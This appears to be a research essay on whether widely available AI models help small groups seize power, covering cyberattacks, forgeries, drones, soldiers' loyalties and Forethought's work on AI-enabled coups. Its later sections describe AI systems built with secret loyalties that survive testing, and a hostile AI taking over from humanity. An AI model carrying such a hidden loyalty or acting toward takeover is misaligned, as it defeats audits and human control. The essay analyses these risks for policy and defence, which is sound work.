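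| Political persuasion | Yes | No | It never reaches most people | Yes |
| Machine-written posts and fake accounts | Yes, for short posts | Not for text, partly for accounts | Quickly, once a platform acts | Yes |
| Forged recordings | Yes against viewers, less so against the best detectors | Unknown | Minutes for a newsroom, hours for the public | Yes |
| Gabon and Ukraine | Yes, and sometimes no model is necessary | No | Hours, if the leader is free to speak | Yes |
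| Long-range drones | No | Nearly, against one type of drone | Months or more | Yes |
| Small drones near the target | Yes | Perhaps, for one person or base | Months of preparation, seconds once a drone is in the air | Yes |

The clearest threshold tasks are the attack on unpatched Firefox, political persuasion, and fooling people with a short post or a forged video. Open-weight models already do these well enough. Small drones need even less, and in Gabon the disputed video was genuine, so nobody needed a model. The search for unknown flaws is partly a contest, because the attacker can use only flaws that the defender's model has missed. So is getting a forgery past the newest detectors. Nobody has tested whether an open-weight model could have built the PHP2Shell attack. With long-range drones, the contest depends mostly on engines, factories and crews, and large AI models play a minor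 role.

Garfinkel and Dafoe rest their hopes for defenders on saturation, which looks possible where defenders have something limited to cover, such as one program, one president or one air base. Ukraine came close to it against propeller drones before Russia switched to jet drones. Firefox needs faster updates along with more searching for flaws, because each fix briefly gives attackers an opening before users install it. The owners of many PHP servers will never install the fix. Nobody can cover every private conversation, and one short post contains too little evidence for a detector, though a platform can watch all its accounts. Nobody has shown that the newest detectors of forged recordings work as well on forgeries in circulation as they do in the laboratory. They are also no use against unfounded doubts about a genuine video.

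The cases differ most in how a defense reaches the people it protects. Firefox updates itself, but whoever runs a PHP server has to update PHP. A newsroom can run a detector in minutes, but the result then has to reach the public like any other news. Most people who hear a false claim never have a conversation that corrects it. Interceptors and shelters take months to build, so work on them has to start long before a small drone is launched.

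Every case has at least a partial remedy that doesn't require a better model. Safer programming languages are only a partial remedy for unknown flaws, because they prevent whole classes of mistakes but not others. The other remedies include faster updates, account histories, signed videos, cheap interceptors and a rule that no unit stands down because of a recording. Most of them have to be in place before the crisis.

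### When a better model helps the defender

A frontier model helps a defender most when it produces something once that everyone can use in time, such as a repaired browser or a detector that one team retrains and every broadcaster downloads. It helps much less where the limit is delivery, attention or physical coverage, because the repair still has to be installed on the server, people have to listen to the argument, and the interceptor has to be near the power station.

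Let s be the share of attacks that a defense stops where it is in place, and v the share of possible targets that have it in time. If attackers choose targets at random, the defense stops this share of all attacks:

s × v

Suppose a software fix stops 90% of attacks on servers that have it, and half of the servers have it. It then stops 45% of attacks overall. If a better model improved the fix so that it stopped 99%, the total would rise to 49.5%. Installing the original fix on 80% of the servers would raise the total to 72%.

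Attackers who can look for unprotected targets do better than this. If a government has 20 election offices and each is 95% likely to have installed an update, the chance that at least one hasn't is 64%. At 99% per office, it is still 18%. The officers need to find only one such office, however well the update protects the others.

The lag protects defenders only if it is longer than the time they need to find and deliver a remedy. Four to seven months is more than enough for a browser update that takes a week. It would also cover the ten weeks that the PHP repair took, but not the years that some owners wait before updating. It would also be too short for a case like Ukraine's, which needed a year and a half after the first warning to bring a jet-powered interceptor into service.

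A frontier model can shorten some of these delays. It could help test a repair, for example, or update a neglected server. But the server's owner has to agree first, and people who neglect their servers are presumably slow to give permission too.

### From damage to power

Even if the officers black out part of the capital on election night, they still don't govern anything. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Gartzke (2013) distinguishes two ways force can serve a political aim. An attacker can hurt an opponent, or threaten to, until the opponent gives in. Or the attacker can conquer, which means capturing and controlling the people or resources in some place. Gartzke argues that the internet is usually a worse tool than ordinary force for both.

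Cyberattacks are a poor tool for conquest because most of the damage is temporary. Engineers can usually get a power grid or an airport running again quickly and at modest cost, so an outage changes who holds power only if the attacker uses the time for something else. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still required infantry to break through. Four hours without telephones may greatly help the officers if they have two companies of soldiers outside the defense ministry, but without soldiers they will not hold the ministry when service returns.

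Threats have a different problem, because the target has to believe that the attacker can do serious and lasting harm. If the officers threaten to shut down the grid unless the president resigns, the president can ask for proof, and any proof helps the engineers find and fix the weakness. If the officers stay anonymous, the president doesn't know whom to give in to, or whether giving in would end the attacks.

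Gartzke concludes that cyberwar will mostly benefit states that already have strong armies, not marginal groups. By the same reasoning, a serving general or sitting president would gain more from a cheap cyberattack than a dozen dismissed officers would, because a general or president commands people who can take advantage of the disruption. Gartzke was writing about wars between states. A few hours can decide a coup but seldom a war, so temporary damage is probably more useful to a usurper than to an invading country, though the usurper still needs soldiers to exploit it.

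### Which side soldiers expect to win

The officers therefore need soldiers to obey them, or at least to stay out of the way. In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied how soldiers choose a side, using a database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers in Ghana. Orbach (2017) reviews the book in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their decision. They joined the side they thought would win, for their own sake and that of their soldiers. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which everyone tries to guess what everyone else will do.

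A simple calculation, which isn't Singh's, shows how much the guess matters. Let p be a soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, J the punishment for joining a coup that fails, and L the punishment for opposing one that succeeds. A soldier who wants only to avoid punishment joins if

p > J / (J + L)

If J is ten years in prison and L is one year, the soldier joins only if the coup looks more than 91% likely to succeed. If the officers raise L to ten years as well, the threshold falls to 50%.

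Forgeries and fake accounts can raise p. A general's cloned voice and a few hundred messages saying that other brigades have joined might convince soldiers for a few hours that the coup has already won. If enough of them act on that belief, the coup does win. This may be the most valuable use of a lagging model for a usurper, and it could be worth more than an outage, because an outage would also keep the officers' own announcements off the air.

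Singh also found that coups by senior generals succeed more often than those by junior officers, because generals have more influence over what everyone else hears and believes. The dismissed officers have no rank to use, but a forged recording of a general might let them briefly use his authority.

A government can also try to convince people that its side will win. During the coup attempt in the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that the plotters were feeble old generals whose troops were deserting them, and some of this was untrue. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers wouldn't obey, and called off the attack on the parliament. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a major television station and announced their success, which is the right strategy under Singh's theory. But President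 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates beliefs and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and the database leaves out everything before 1950. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and nobody important could support it any longer, because soldiers regarded his word as final. Few countries have anyone with that authority. Where a court or an elected president comes close, a clear early statement from that court or president may persuade soldiers more than any forensic report on a forged video.

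Orbach also doubts that plotters can still silence everyone else, because a modern country has so many communication channels. He expects the winners of future coups to spread their own version of events and make the other side's news look fake. Today's open-weight models can help with both.

### Holding the country afterward

A group that takes the capital may still not control the country. Myanmar's military seized power in 2021, and by late 2024 it fully controlled only 21% of the territory, according to a BBC study cited by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The military recovered some of the lost ground in 2025.

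A domain that favors attack makes power easier to seize but also harder to keep, because a usurper who wins becomes a defender. If the officers could easily break into a ministry, their opponents can now do it just as easily. The officers also have to protect all the refineries, broadcasting towers and unpatched servers they have taken over.

Opponents of the coup in Myanmar fitted cheap, Chinese-made commercial drones with explosives and won decisive breakthroughs with them in 2023, according to The Star's *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024). Kannan (2026), in *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*, describes how drones let young fighters with few bullets and no air force strike from above, which only the military could do before. Resistance forces captured 28 towns in a campaign called Operation 1027.

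The advantage lasted about two years. The junta copied the rebels' drones, and by December 2025 it seemed to have 19 different models from China, Russia and Iran, according to The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025). The rebels had neither jammers nor air defenses to stop them. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, Su Mon Thant, an analyst at the conflict monitor ACLED, explained that the military can order a thousand drones from China at once, while the resistance is trying to get two in three months. China also brokered ceasefires with one of the rebel armies, and ACLED's *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* dates the start of the military's recovery to them.

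The new ruler has more to defend, but also has the state's money and foreign suppliers. In Myanmar, money and suppliers mattered more than being first with a cheap weapon. The reports don't mention AI models as a factor. The outcome might be different for a usurper without a powerful ally.

Taking over the government doesn't necessarily give officers access to its AI models either, because a developer could refuse to serve a junta. The officers might then have to govern with the same open-weight model they used for the coup. A president who stays in office illegally is in a better position, because the government already has contracts that the developer would have to decide to end.

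### Exclusive access and wide access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the best-known report on the subject, is mainly about people who have the best AI rather than an older model. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They worry most about the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

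Forethought names three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could give AI systems a secret loyalty that survives testing and passes to later generations. A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI abilities. Exclusive access makes the other two worse. For example, a company head with far better AI than the auditors could hide a secret loyalty from them.

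Forethought argues that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same abilities, because others could keep it in check. But companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI does most AI research, a few months' lead could mean an enormous difference in ability. The leading company could run millions of copies of a model that nobody else has and that perhaps few outsiders know exists.

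This would also remove an obstacle that cyberattacks and drone strikes leave in place, which is that even dictators depend on people who can refuse an order. Forethought regards that refusal as a crucial check on power throughout history. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. If machines did the soldiers' work and obeyed one person, that person wouldn't need to persuade even one battalion. The danger depends on armies deploying such machines, or on someone building them in secret, and no army seems to have replaced its soldiers yet. Soldiering may also be a threshold task, in which case an older model would eventually be good enough, though the officers would still need the robots.

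*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (May 2026) comes closer to the situation of the dismissed officers. It argues that abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview will spread to competitors and eventually to open-weight models, so that a smaller group with less technical skill could disrupt important systems at a decisive moment. The essay calls this a smaller "minimum viable coalition".

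In its six-step scenario, a small group gets early or privileged access to hacking AI, finds weak points in politically important systems, and times an attack for a disputed election or another crisis. The disruption weakens institutions and public trust. The group then uses its existing contacts in politics, the bureaucracy or the security forces to claim authority. Defenders struggle to respond because some of them have much better tools and information than others.

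According to the essay, Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. The later steps, in which the group actually takes power, depend on the contacts it already has. If a coup needs five hackers and 600 soldiers, a model that replaces the hackers reduces the number of people needed by less than 1%.

The model could make a larger difference while the plot is still secret. Suppose each person has a 1% monthly risk of exposing the plot, the same invented figure as in the drone plot. Twelve officers and five hackers then have a 13% chance of keeping it secret for a year. If the model replaces the hackers, the chance rises to 24%. Wider access to hacking AI could therefore make coup attempts more common without making them much more likely to succeed once they begin.

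The essay calls access control the nearer-term risk, because a handful of companies decide who gets the strongest models and who can defend themselves against them, but it doesn't reject Forethought's concern. *The coup that arrived early* argues that Forethought's warning has already come true with Mythos and Project Glasswing. That overstates what happened. Anthropic, a private company, gained a lot of influence over who could secure their software by restricting access to Mythos, but within five months GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos at building exploits, and Forethought was describing AI much stronger than Mythos.

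The governments most at risk may not have the best models. Commenters on the May essay suspect that the most vulnerable countries have weak institutions, a few critical computer systems and little civilian control over the army, and one says that their governments have no relationship with frontier AI companies. These governments can buy models on general sale, but restricted models went first to selected partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. A government without access to the restricted models would have had little or no head start over the officers in finding software flaws.

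In the near future, an open-weight model seems more likely to help a usurper cause a night of confusion than take over a government. Exclusive access to a leading model is the greater long-term danger, because it could provide the obedience that an older model can't.

The remedies partly conflict. Forethought wants several independent groups to have strong AI, but wide access also helps attackers. As a compromise, Forethought proposes using strong hacking models to secure governments and essential infrastructure before those models become widely available. Project Glasswing tried something like this. Forethought would ideally give the public access to the best AI for general planning and office work. If that is too dangerous, it would still give access to auditors, the legislature and many people inside the company, so that no single leader has it alone.

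### Biological threats

Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model would easily find a cure. They think the spread of models in biology may pose an unacceptable risk even where performance has not hit a ceiling and the leader still has an advantage. Some specialized biological models also need far less computing power than general ones, so training costs keep fewer people out. Governments can instead control physical inputs. Pilz and colleagues mention controlling laboratory equipment and screening synthetic DNA orders, which can work whichever side has the better model.

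A disease would be a poor weapon for someone who wants to govern. It could infect the officers' own soldiers and families as easily as the president's guards, and it wouldn't make civil servants follow orders. It is better suited to coercion, since a threat can work through fear alone. Even then, the officers would be threatening a country they plan to live in, which makes the threat less believable. A group that wanted only to extort money or kill people wouldn't have that problem, so biological attacks are a serious danger even though they are an unlikely way to take power.

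### Whether the balance ever changes much

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (O'Keefe, 2024) replies to an essay arguing that new technology doesn't shift the balance between attack and defense by much. The essay's main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person since 1400. The rate varies enormously from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computer security looks similar, in that hackers neither disappeared nor took over the world when computing became millions of times cheaper after the 1970s.

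One explanation is that every attacker also has to defend, so a cheaper way to attack threatens the attacker too. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* adds an economic reason. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any defense that cost less than the carrier. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more the defender can afford to spend on stopping it. Ukraine's cheap interceptors fit this explanation well.

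O'Keefe objects that war deaths don't measure the balance between attack and defense, which is specific to two opponents and usually to the territory they are fighting over. Strong defenses can increase deaths by making wars longer, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and control of land has clearly become more concentrated over the long run. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four most powerful groups could have held 100,000 years ago.

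O'Keefe also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but since then several have in each century. A commenter replies that earlier wars may have been just as destructive where they took place, but involved a smaller part of the world. By the commenter's figure, for example, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the local population. If the commenter is right, the trend may reflect larger wars more than deadlier weapons.

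For a coup, the most important objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many states have destroyed others while they had an advantage, and a later return to the normal balance didn't help the losers. O'Keefe is concerned with a hostile AI taking over from humanity, but the point applies equally to a usurper who needs an advantage for only one night.

The economic argument also holds only if defenders notice the danger and pay for defenses in time. Russia didn't do so before Operation Spiderweb. War on the Rocks notes that attempts to forecast changes in the balance have often failed, so even a careful government may prepare for the wrong attack. In a war, a country that survives the first surprise can usually still build shelters or interceptors, but a government that loses power in a coup has no later chance to improve its defenses.
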